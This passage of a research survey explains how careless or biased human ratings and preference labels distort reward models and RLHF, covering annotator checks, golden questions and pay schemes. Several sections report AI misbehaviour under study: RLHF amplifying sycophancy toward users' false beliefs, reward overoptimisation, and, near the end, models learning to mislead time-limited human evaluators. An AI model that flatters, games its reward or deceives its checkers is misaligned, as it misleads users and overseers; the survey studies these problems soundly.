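A ten-point improvement is about twice what Clark and colleagues got from three practice passages, but it leaves people far below the 90% that Russell and colleagues' readers reached. Those readers had months or years of experience and read articles about seven times as long, which offered more chances to spot signs of machine writing. Training can also help with images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a 30-minute course raised analysts' accuracy at spotting AI-generated images by about nine points, from 72%.

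Some studies suggest that people can get better at recognising AI text without being told the answers. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), news readers could not reliably tell AI text from human text overall, but accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items. It fell after about 30, which the paper attributes to fatigue. However, the 1,054 participants gave only 2,318 judgments, about two each, so the figures for later items must come from a few persistent readers, who may have been better from the start.

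GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there is little evidence on how well trained readers identify text from newer models. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports that one reader correctly classified 108 of 120 research paper introductions as written by scientists or by Claude. The reader had first studied a summary of the project's insights, along with guidelines on how such introductions build an argument. There was no unbriefed reader for comparison, so we can't tell how much the briefing helped.

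Untrained readers can still tell newer models' text from human writing to some degree. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people judged untouched posts and posts revised by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Google's Gemma. They correctly identified 43.0% of the altered posts and 67.3% of the human ones, with "don't know" counted as a miss. Excluding those answers gives a *d′* of roughly 0.7, which is weak but above chance. Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't make the altered posts harder to identify. Readers identified 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% when the prompt simply asked for a refined version.

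### A rating from someone who did not read

Story ratings have no right answer to check against, so a "4" that someone clicks after 13 seconds goes into the average alongside a "4" from a teacher who read the story twice. Readers of the resulting paper seldom have a way to tell the two apart. Of 45 papers that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed, 35 did not report workers' pay, and only one reported how long the work took.

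Asking for written reasons, as Clark and colleagues did, used to expose some of these people, but chatbots have weakened that check. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters suspected that a language model had written 17.9% of the answers to a survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The paper suggests that they could spot so many because few respondents were trying to hide their use of a model.

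Uninformative ratings narrow the measured gap between a good system and a bad one, and differences between groups of workers can then reverse their ranking. In a study by Karpinska and colleagues, workers outside the main English-speaking countries gave human-written stories 3.45 for coherence, while workers in English-speaking countries gave GPT-2's stories 3.82. A researcher who compared those two scores would conclude that GPT-2 wrote more coherently than people did.

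Buying more ratings is an expensive way to make up for uninformative ones. If 42% of ratings carry no information, measured differences shrink to 58% of their true size, and detecting them takes about three times as many ratings. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 to have workers rate 200 stories and $187.50 to have teachers do it. Tripling the workers' ratings would bring their total cost to about $430, and the workers would still have no human story to compare with GPT-2's.

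## How careless preference labels reach the reward model

A careless preference label can change how a chatbot behaves, through the reward model trained on it, whereas a careless rating in a research paper distorts only one average. Random guesses do fairly little harm, but shortcuts that many annotators share can train the chatbot to do the opposite of what careful annotators want.

### From a click to a score

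When an annotator picks answer A over answer B, the reward model receives the prompt, both answers and a label marking A as preferred. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that such a label gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. The label also doesn't show whether the annotator read B.

Developers usually turn labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If *D* is A's reward minus B's, then

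probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*D*))

This is the logistic function. When *D* is 0, each answer wins half the time, and when *D* is 1.39, A wins 80% of the time. Solving for *D* gives the reward gap that fits when a share *p* of the labels favor A: *D* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make each recorded choice more probable, and a surprising label changes them more than an expected one. If the model currently gives A an 80% chance of being preferred to B, a label for A widens the gap between their scores by an amount proportional to 0.2, while a label for B narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.8. A careless click on B therefore changes the gap four times as much as a careful click on A. The gap settles when the model's predicted probability for A matches the share of labels that favor A.

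A careless label may go uncorrected because no other annotator labeled the same pair. HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 169,000 comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, has one label per pair. With such data, the reward model can average out careless labels only across pairs that it treats as similar.

### Guesses shrink the gap, shortcuts can reverse it

Suppose attentive annotators prefer A 80% of the time, but 30% of all labels are random clicks. A's share of the labels falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71%, and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, though A still scores higher. Developers can counter this random inattention by collecting three labels per pair and taking the majority, which would favour A about 80% of the time. If they know how often people guess, they can also build that rate into the formula, as did Christiano and colleagues, who assumed a rate of 10%.

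Suppose that attentive annotators prefer the shorter of two answers 65% of the time, but 30% of annotators always pick the longer one to avoid reading both. The shorter answer then wins only 0.7 × 0.65, or 45.5%, of the labels. Its reward advantage of 0.62 becomes a disadvantage of 0.18, so the reward model learns to score the longer answer higher, even though most attentive annotators prefer the shorter one. If only 23% of annotators always picked the longer answer, the labels would split evenly.

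More labels make this directional error worse. The longer answer would receive more of the labels than the shorter one about 79% of the time with 100 labels, and 99.8% of the time with 1,000. A majority vote among three annotators would lower the shorter answer's share from 45.5% to 43%.

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training, but this wouldn't reveal the problem either if the same annotators supplied those labels. A model that favours longer answers would match 54.5% of them, so it would score higher than a model that had learned what attentive readers want, which would match 45.5%.

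### How training amplifies the error

When developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, they add a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this step in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by *e*^(β*D*), where *D* is the difference between the two answers' scores and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

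Suppose a chatbot originally writes long and short answers equally often, and the reward model mistakenly scores long answers 0.18 higher. If β is 1, the chatbot will write the long answer 54.5% of the time, matching the annotators' labels. That rises to 86% if β is 10 and 99% if β is 25, so a slight bias in the labels becomes a strong one in the chatbot. Random inattention doesn't have this effect. At a β of 10, the chatbot would choose A more than 99.9% of the time whether the gap was 1.39 or 0.90.

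Developers can also have the chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The size of the gap in scores then doesn't matter. If half the chatbot's answers are long and the reward model always scores long ones slightly higher, the highest-scoring of four answers will be long 94% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues mainly study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with *e*^(β × reward) across the original model's answers. Under gentle training, this reduces to whether answers that agree with the false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Harder training gives more weight to extreme scores, so a few agreeable answers with very high scores can make sycophancy more common even when corrections score higher on average. The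 effect also depends on how often the original model agrees with false claims. If it almost never does, training has little to amplify.

They derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. To apply it, the developer must know which behaviour the labels wrongly favour and be able to recognise that behaviour in an answer.

The chatbot may improve for a while before the damage shows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators and trained a second one to imitate it. As they optimised against the imitation, the score from the original first rose and then fell.

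### Reward models trained on wrong labels

Experiments confirm that reward models can tolerate many guessed labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes models trained on data in which random labels replaced some of the real ones. With a quarter of the labels random, the model picked the better answer 80% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test. With three quarters random, it still did so 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, only when all the labels were random.

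These accuracy figures miss part of the damage because they count only which answer scores higher, not by how much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) also measured the reward gap, after reversing a random share of the HH-RLHF labels and training a smaller and a larger reward model on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Half of all guesses are wrong, so those shares correspond to guessing on about 33% and 65% of pairs. If one answer is preferred 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the gap halves when 22% of the labels are reversed, which is between the shares Wu found for the two models.

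Reversing labels also made the scores depend more on answer length. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random errors by annotators may therefore give the reward model a consistent bias toward longer answers, perhaps because length is easier to learn than whatever else made an answer better.

Errors on close pairs seem to matter most. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu takes this as a warning because annotators are least sure about close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the group, and an annotator who guesses still gets half of them right, so the experiment shows the effect of systematic error more than of guessing.

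Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. One model had been trained with half its labels reversed, which made them no better than random guesses. The scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, but a model trained on the original labels scored those picks no higher than randomly chosen answers. A developer who watched only the first model's scores would have thought the chatbot was improving.

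### How annotators read, and whether they repeat themselves

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how annotators read for *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They paid 300 Prolific workers $3 each to complete a tutorial and compare ten pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. The text was blurry, and annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Many decided before finishing. The words they skipped clustered near the end of the answers, especially the answer they rejected, so a mistake in a closing paragraph could easily have escaped them.

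Annotators who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text (58% of the words) as those who disagreed (57%). From this, de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the labels. This is weak evidence, because two people who both skip the ending can miss the same mistake and still agree. Agreement was higher among annotators who reread something and lower among those who went back and forth between the two answers, presumably because the answers were close in quality.

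Researchers can measure consistency more directly by asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, Prolific workers earned $14 an hour comparing answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The researchers removed 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. This isn't a rate of carelessness, since an incomplete pair may not be the annotator's fault.

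Ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent where they had originally called one answer "much" better (74%) than where they had called it "slightly" better (59%), although chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some of the changes were probably to a tie rather than to the other answer.

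Annotators could repeat their own choices 68% of the time for two different reasons. They might have an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer in every pair, which gives a repeat rate of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Or they might guess at random on 64% of the pairs and always choose the same answer on the rest. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to look at which pairs and which people account for the changed choices.

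Agreement between different people is similar or lower. Guessing would give 50% in the first four rows of the table.

| Who chose | Year | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and its HH-RLHF annotators | 2022 | 63% |
| de Langis and colleagues' annotators and the original HH-RLHF annotators | 2025 | 59% |
| Wu's annotators and the original HH-RLHF annotators | 2026 | 56% |
| Two experts comparing research reports | 2026 | 71% |
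| The same person three days apart | 2026 | 68% |

The experts' figure comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for which three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. All three agreed on 58% of the pairs, while three people guessing would agree on 25%. The experts agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life, which suggests that some of their disagreement was over taste.

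*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the HH-RLHF labels are noise. That is close to the 37% of choices on which Anthropic's researchers and annotators disagreed. If some of those disagreements were matters of opinion, 39% is too high an estimate of the share of labels that were careless.

### Experts against crowd workers

MultiPref, a 2024 dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has labels from two crowd workers and two screened experts for every pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two groups' labels. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the pairs, counting ties as a separate answer, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two members of each group agreed with each other. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

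These figures don't prove that experts and crowd workers want different things. If four annotators from a single group each had an 80% chance of choosing the same answer and were split into two pairs, some disagreement between the pairs would arise by chance. In cases where the members of each pair agreed with each other, the two pairs would choose opposite answers 11% of the time. Jha would need to compare experts with other experts in the same way to find out how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise.

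Switching between expert and crowd labels did not change the ranking of MultiPref's six models, though Jha calculates that a ranking of ten models would probably have changed somewhere. Jha suspects that the choice of labels affects reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual labels, but did not train one to test this. The Bradley-Terry arithmetic implies that chance differences between the groups would mostly average out in a reward model too if it saw enough similar pairs, but that any difference shared by all the crowd workers would remain.

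The choice of annotators still matters when developers use a model as the judge. All three models Jha tested agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option they rejected and then ask them to explain the choice. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. Wu ran the same kind of experiment on preference annotators.

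Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, they saw the selected answer alone on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 didn't object to any.

One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and picked the one about the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

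The 91% figure does not mean that 91% of preference labels are unreliable. The participants had already made their choices, and nobody swaps answers on a real labelling platform. The page hid the other answer, so participants had to rely on memory to notice the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that this was not the answer they had chosen, so some people may have noticed a swap and kept quiet without being counted. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation.

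The result weakens the case for Zhao, Rush and Goyal's suggestion to check Chatbot Arena annotators by asking for their reasons. An annotator can write a fluent, specific reason for either answer. The reason shows that they read the text, but not that they preferred that answer when they clicked.

### Taste, values or carelessness?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreement has causes other than carelessness. They looked at pairs where annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had a strong preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from NVIDIA. They then read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. The most common cause was length, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, someone who asks whether a gold or silver necklace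 makes a better gift might want a 53-word answer or a 356-word one. Other disagreements concerned formatting, vague prompts, or whether the chatbot should have refused. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24% of the disagreements in the two samples, respectively.

People clearly differ in their preferences about things like length and format, but the method can't show how often this explains why their labels disagree. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a researcher can find a plausible reason for a disagreement even if one annotator clicked at random.

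Repeat labels can help distinguish differences in taste from guessing. If two annotators disagree because of taste, each should make the same choice again, while a guesser will often switch. Suppose each annotator has some probability of choosing A on a given pair. The rate at which annotators agree with themselves, minus the rate at which they agree with each other, is then twice the variance of that probability across annotators. If everyone guesses, both rates are 50% and the difference is zero. If half the annotators always choose the short answer and half always choose the long one, they agree with themselves every time and with each other half the time, so the difference is 50 percentage points.

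Researchers can make this comparison only if several people judge the same pairs of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't provide it because each person judged answers to their own questions.

However, repeated questions don't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer to save effort, because their choices are consistent and look the same as those of someone who prefers detailed answers. To catch that annotator, an employer needs another check, such as a golden question whose longer answer is wrong.

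Inconsistent ratings aren't always careless either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give an answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator rated the same reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The user had written "Hello" and the chatbot had offered to help. An attentive person might also rate that reply inconsistently, because there is so little to judge.

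Another annotator rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. A reader could reasonably find the reply balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone had changed their rating of an identical reply by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to having no real opinion, 32% to opinions formed on the spot, and only 9% to problems such as misunderstanding the task or not reading. These are the researchers' own interpretations of a small sample, but they also report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

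Discarding inconsistent annotators can change the majority verdict. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But high ratings could also make annotators look consistent, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

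### The rater-state hypothesis

Even careful annotators could err in the same direction if their working conditions affected them in the same way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained stress or distressing material changes what annotators reward. Annotators under strain might favour answers that offer immediate comfort, validate feelings unconditionally and put off practical advice. Nobody has tested the hypothesis yet.

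They calculate how a small shift in labels could change a chatbot's answers. They assume, for illustration, that a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, and that strain makes those annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. That answer's overall share would then rise from 50% to 53%, which is a reward advantage of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry formula. At a β of 10, a chatbot that had been equally likely to give either answer would give the comforting one 77% of the time.

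Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and might not help much to measure it, because people who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting content may make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

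They make five predictions. The most direct is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, but only the companies have the records to check it. The other four concern finished models:

- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
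- Affected models should give distressed users much more validation than redirection towards help or solutions.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models should respond supportively where others give a stock refusal.

Deliberately training a chatbot to be warm with unhappy users could produce all four patterns even if no annotators were strained. The evidence that data workers suffer psychological strain also comes mainly from content moderation, and it is unclear how many preference annotators work under similar conditions.

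Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, to check whether they can measure the comforting style reliably. The pilot can't show where the style comes from. To investigate that, they suggest comparing annotators' choices under neutral and stressful conditions. This experiment would need ethical review because it could harm participants.

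## Checking and paying the annotators

A company that buys preference labels can't see how much effort went into them. Careful annotators and those who click at random both submit a list of As and Bs, and since the choice is often a matter of taste, there may be no right answer to check it against. Developers also can't trace the finished chatbot's faults to one careless annotator, because they train it on labels from many people, often mixed with AI-generated ones.

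Two papers by largely the same team treat checking and paying annotators as a problem of contract design. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how a company can estimate how careful an annotator is and what it should pay based on that estimate. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) extend the mathematics and test hidden check questions on paid workers.

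### Who moves when

The company first announces a base payment, a bonus, how many labels it will check and how many of those must pass. The annotator then either turns the job down or accepts it and decides how careful to be. Finally, the company checks the labels and pays. Economists call this a principal-agent model. The difficulty is that the annotator has to make the effort to be careful, while the company gets most of the benefit.

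Both papers describe care with a single number. In the simplest version, η (eta) is the share of items the annotator judges properly, and the annotator flips a coin on the rest. Raising η takes more effort the closer it gets to 1, since the last few lapses are the hardest to avoid. The annotator weighs that effort against the expected pay, and the company weighs the pay against the value of better labels. The papers also assume annotators dislike risk, so an annotator would rather have a certain $10 than an even chance of $5 or $15.

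### Three ways to estimate care

The company can have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the annotator agrees. It can slip some pairs in twice and count how often the annotator repeats the same choice. Or it can mix in golden questions, whose answers it already knows. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the first two methods follow the same formula:

probability of passing a check = (1 + *c*η) / 2

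An annotator who clicks at random (η = 0) passes a check half the time, while a fully careful one passes (1 + *c*)/2 of the time, so *c* measures how well a check distinguishes the two. For expert checks, *c* is high when the questions are clear-cut and the expert shares the annotator's tastes. For repeated pairs, it is high when careful annotators make the same choice each time.

Expert checks reveal little when the questions are close calls. Liu and colleagues calculated the fewest checks that any method of this kind would need to tell a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on 10% or 20% of items. On three of four preference datasets, the minimum was between 100 and 500 checks per annotator, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, that could mean checking several hundred each week. A company that could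 afford this might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, though their work would need checking too.

Liu and colleagues therefore favour repeated pairs, which need no expert and don't penalise annotators with unusual tastes. Their main simulation of pay schemes assumes that a careful annotator makes the same choice 99% of the time, but they also try less consistent annotators. The 99% figure looks optimistic, because annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice only 68% of the time, though some of them may have been guessing. If careful annotators are that inconsistent, *c* is 0.36 instead of 0.98, and the company needs far more repeats.

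The formula also assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer passes every repeated question, but fails half of the golden questions if the longer answer is wrong in half of them.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose a careful annotator passes 90% of checks and a random clicker passes 50%. If the company used two checks and required annotators to pass both, it would reject 19% of careful annotators and accept 25% of clickers. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, it would reject 7% of careful annotators and accept 5.5% of clickers. Thirteen checks with a pass mark of ten bring both error rates below 5%, and 25 checks with a pass mark of 19 bring both below 1%.

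Most careless annotators probably guess on only some items, which makes them much harder to catch than annotators who guess on everything. The table shows how many checks the company needs to keep both errors at about 5%.

| Annotator to tell apart from a careful one | Passes | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses on every item | 50% | 13 |
| Guesses on half of the items | 70% | about 40 |
| Guesses on a fifth of the items | 82% | about 200 |

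These figures depend heavily on careful people passing 90% of checks. If they passed only 68%, as in the repeated comparisons, the company would need about 80 checks to catch even the annotator who guesses on everything.

More checks also make the same bonus a stronger incentive. Under the two-check rule, a careful annotator earns a $1 bonus 81% of the time and a clicker 25% of the time, so being careful is worth an extra 56 cents on average. Under the thirteen-check rule, it is worth an extra 92 cents.

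### Why a bonus leaves room to coast

Under the thirteen-check rule, an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items still wins the bonus 81% of the time, compared with 97% for a fully careful one. The guessing costs the annotator only 16 cents on average, and some annotators will value the saved effort more than that.

More checks make this shortcut less attractive, but they also make it safer to aim just above the pass mark. Careful annotators need a wide margin against bad luck when there are only a handful of checks, but luck matters less over hundreds, so they can reduce their effort until only a thin margin is left. Both papers prove that this response limits what a bonus can achieve. The chance of a good annotator missing the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of checks, *n*, if annotators didn't adjust their effort, but because they do, it shrinks only in proportion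 to 1/√(*n* log *n*).

The company's loss, compared with what it would get if it could observe care directly, shrinks at the same rate. Annotators who dislike risk want compensation for the chance of missing the bonus through bad luck, so an unreliable test costs the company money even when everyone works hard.

*How Humans Help LLMs* compares the bonus with linear pay, in which every passed check adds a little to the wage. Under linear pay, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and Liu and colleagues prove that no pay scheme can make it shrink faster. To halve the loss, a company with 100 checks would need about 200 under linear pay and about 320 under a bonus. These results apply to large numbers of checks and don't show which scheme is cheaper with twenty.

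Liu and colleagues point out in the golden-questions paper that a bonus has the advantage of letting the company set a standard, because an annotator who wants the bonus has to aim above the pass mark. Linear pay has no pass mark, so the company has less control over how much care annotators take.

The proofs give the company limited practical help. To set the right bonus, it would have to know how much annotators dislike effort and risk, which the model assumes it does. The results also depend on annotators disliking risk. If they cared only about their average pay, and the company could vary their wages without limit, a single check would be enough, because the company could make the pay for passing it so much higher than the pay for failing it that full care was worthwhile.

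### What makes a good golden question

According to the golden-questions paper, a golden question must have an answer that is certain, because a question on which careful people split evenly can't distinguish them from guessers. It must also look like all the other questions, or annotators can answer the checks carefully and guess on the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, since annotators can game a small set more easily.

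To find candidates, they use an existing reward model to estimate the probability that people will prefer one answer to the other, and they keep the pairs for which that probability is closest to 0 or 1. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model agreed with the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs with the most extreme probabilities. They suggest that human experts then remove any bad questions.

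They also ran an experiment with 90 Prolific workers, who each compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were checks. Half the workers got real golden questions, and the other half got the same questions with an added line telling them which answer to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting both checks right.

| Type of check | Passed both: accuracy on the other seven | Failed at least one: accuracy on the other seven |
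|---|---|---|
| Golden question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instruction to select an answer | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Golden questions separated the better annotators from the worse ones by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the instructions. That fits the theory, but with 45 people in each group and seven questions per person, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone had the same chance to earn it.

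Workers who failed a golden question were still right 81% of the time, so most of them weren't clicking at random. If they were as able as those who passed, guessing on only about a quarter of the questions would explain their lower accuracy. A company that fired everyone who missed one of two golden questions would lose many usable annotators.

### Fast because sure, or fast because careless

Response time is an attractive further check because labelling software can record it automatically. Psychologists often explain it with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. Evidence for answer A pushes the total up, evidence for B pushes it down, and random noise moves it in both directions. The person decides when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. If A is much better, the total climbs quickly, and if the two are about equal, it takes longer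 to reach either limit. Quick choices should therefore indicate strong preferences.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of this model. Let *D* be the difference in reward between the answers and *a* the distance from the starting point to either limit. The probability of choosing the better answer is then 1/(1 + *e*^(−2*aD*)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a different scale. The average decision time is *a* × tanh(*aD*)/*D*, where tanh is a curve that levels off at 1. With *a* set to 1, the formulas give these values:

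| Reward gap *D* | Chooses the better answer | Average decision time (toss-up = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The choices hardly change between a reward gap of 2 and one of 3, so a company would need many labels to tell the two apart from choices alone, but the decision time falls by almost a third. When *a* is 1, dividing the average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) by the average time gives the reward gap exactly. Sawarni and colleagues prove that using decision times makes the estimates more precise for a simple class of reward models, most of all when preferences are strong.

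They also report clear gains on a dataset of AI-generated images, but that test used no human response times. An existing scoring model supplied the "true" quality of each image, and the researchers simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion formulas. The result shows that their method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but it is uncertain whether they do when labelling preferences.

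Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simplified language model can't always learn a new person's preferences from choices alone, however many it is given. They argue that response times supply the missing information about how strong those preferences are.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times in *ResponseRank*, using the MultiPref dataset. They compared each annotator's times only with that annotator's own times on texts of similar length, and trained the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the annotator chose faster. This model scored 47.2% on the RewardBench 2 test. A model trained with a random order in place of the times scored 47.7%, and one trained on the choices alone scored 52.6%. The same method reached 55.6% when the researchers replaced speed with agreement among the four people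 who had labelled each pair, so the method itself wasn't the problem.

Their main explanation is that the recorded time covered more than making the choice. MultiPref's annotators also had to read the text, say how strong their preference was, rate the answers on several qualities and justify their decision. Within each annotator's work, time had a typical correlation of 0.47 with text length, but only −0.08 with how much the annotators agreed. Sawarni and colleagues anticipate part of this problem, noting that the time needed to take in the options is roughly constant for images but may vary with the text in language tasks.

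Carelessness may have contributed. Kaufmann and colleagues say annotators may skim longer texts, which would weaken the link between length and time. When they compared times across annotators instead of within each person's work, the model did worse on held-out MultiPref labels than it did with random rankings. One explanation they suggest is that habitually fast annotators gave poor labels, which the method then treated as strong preferences.

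If that is right, using speed as a sign of certainty can do more harm than ignoring it, because it gives the most weight to labels from people who didn't read. A company could use golden questions to find out whether fast annotators are sure or guessing. An annotator who decides in four seconds is probably sure of the answers if they get nearly all the golden questions right, and probably guessing if they get only half right.

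### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. The nearest recent figure comes from *A Penny for Your Prompts*, where raters suspected that a language model had written 17.9% of survey answers. Those raters could judge the writing style, but a preference label is only a click, so the rate among preference annotators would be harder to measure and could be quite different.

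Attention checks don't work well for catching annotators who copy a chatbot's answers. A chatbot can follow an instruction to select the second answer, and it will often make the same choice when it sees a pair again. Golden questions may be especially easy for it if the company used a reward model to find them, because the company would have picked the questions on which that model was most certain. An annotator who copies a good chatbot could pass as often as the careful annotator in the example above. Response times don't help much either, since the annotator can wait before clicking.

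Chatbots undermine the contract models, which assume that an annotator can pass the checks reliably only by taking care. An annotator who uses a chatbot can win the bonus with almost no effort, and a larger bonus rewards copying as much as careful reading. The company then pays human wages for AI preferences it could have generated itself. If many annotators use the same chatbot, their labels will also share its biases.

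A better check would be a question that careful people get right and popular chatbots get wrong. Choosing the questions that are easiest for a reward model tends to exclude such questions. The company would also have to keep replacing its check questions as chatbots improved.

### Bonus schemes that are hard to compare

Researchers pay for human judgments in many different ways. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with help from AI. Its search ended in November 2023. Preference labelling is a different task, but it often uses the same platforms. Of the 88 studies that described their pay, 47 combined base pay with a bonus. Most gave no reason for the amount, though a few cited the minimum wage or the platform's recommendation.

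The table sets three schemes from the review beside three from other experiments.

| Scheme | Bonus relative to base pay | How to win it |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel fact-checking, Schmidtová and colleagues | 58% | Pass two attention checks |
| Two-window Turing test, Rahimov and colleagues | 100% | Identify the machine |
| Golden-questions experiment, Liu and colleagues | 50% | Get both checks right |
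| Forecasting study in the review | Up to 100% | Forecast accurately |
| Another study in the review | 200% | Perform well |
| Annotation study in the review | No base pay mentioned | Be one of the two who earn the most virtual money |

The size of a bonus is a poor guide to how strongly it rewards care. In the Turing test, judges facing the persona prompt earned about 10 cents more than guessers would have, or 21% of base pay. In the golden-questions experiment, an annotator who answered each check correctly 90% of the time would earn the bonus 81% of the time, compared with 25% for a guesser. The reward for care would then be 28% of base pay, even though the bonus was half as large relative to base pay as in the Turing test. In a contest with two winners, someone who expects to finish in the middle has little reason to try.

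When a bonus improves people's work in one experiment but not in another, the difference may lie in the rule for winning it. Kaur and colleagues offer a reporting template and a public repository where researchers can record their schemes and the reasons for them. To make the schemes comparable, researchers would also need to report how often a careless worker would win the bonus.

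## Evaluators with only minutes to check an answer

An evaluator can misjudge even something objective, such as whether a program works, if checking it takes longer than the time available. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three or ten minutes to check the work of small language models, before and after training that rewarded simulated human approval. People approved the trained models' work more often, although it was barely more accurate.

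### The tasks, the evaluators and the rewards

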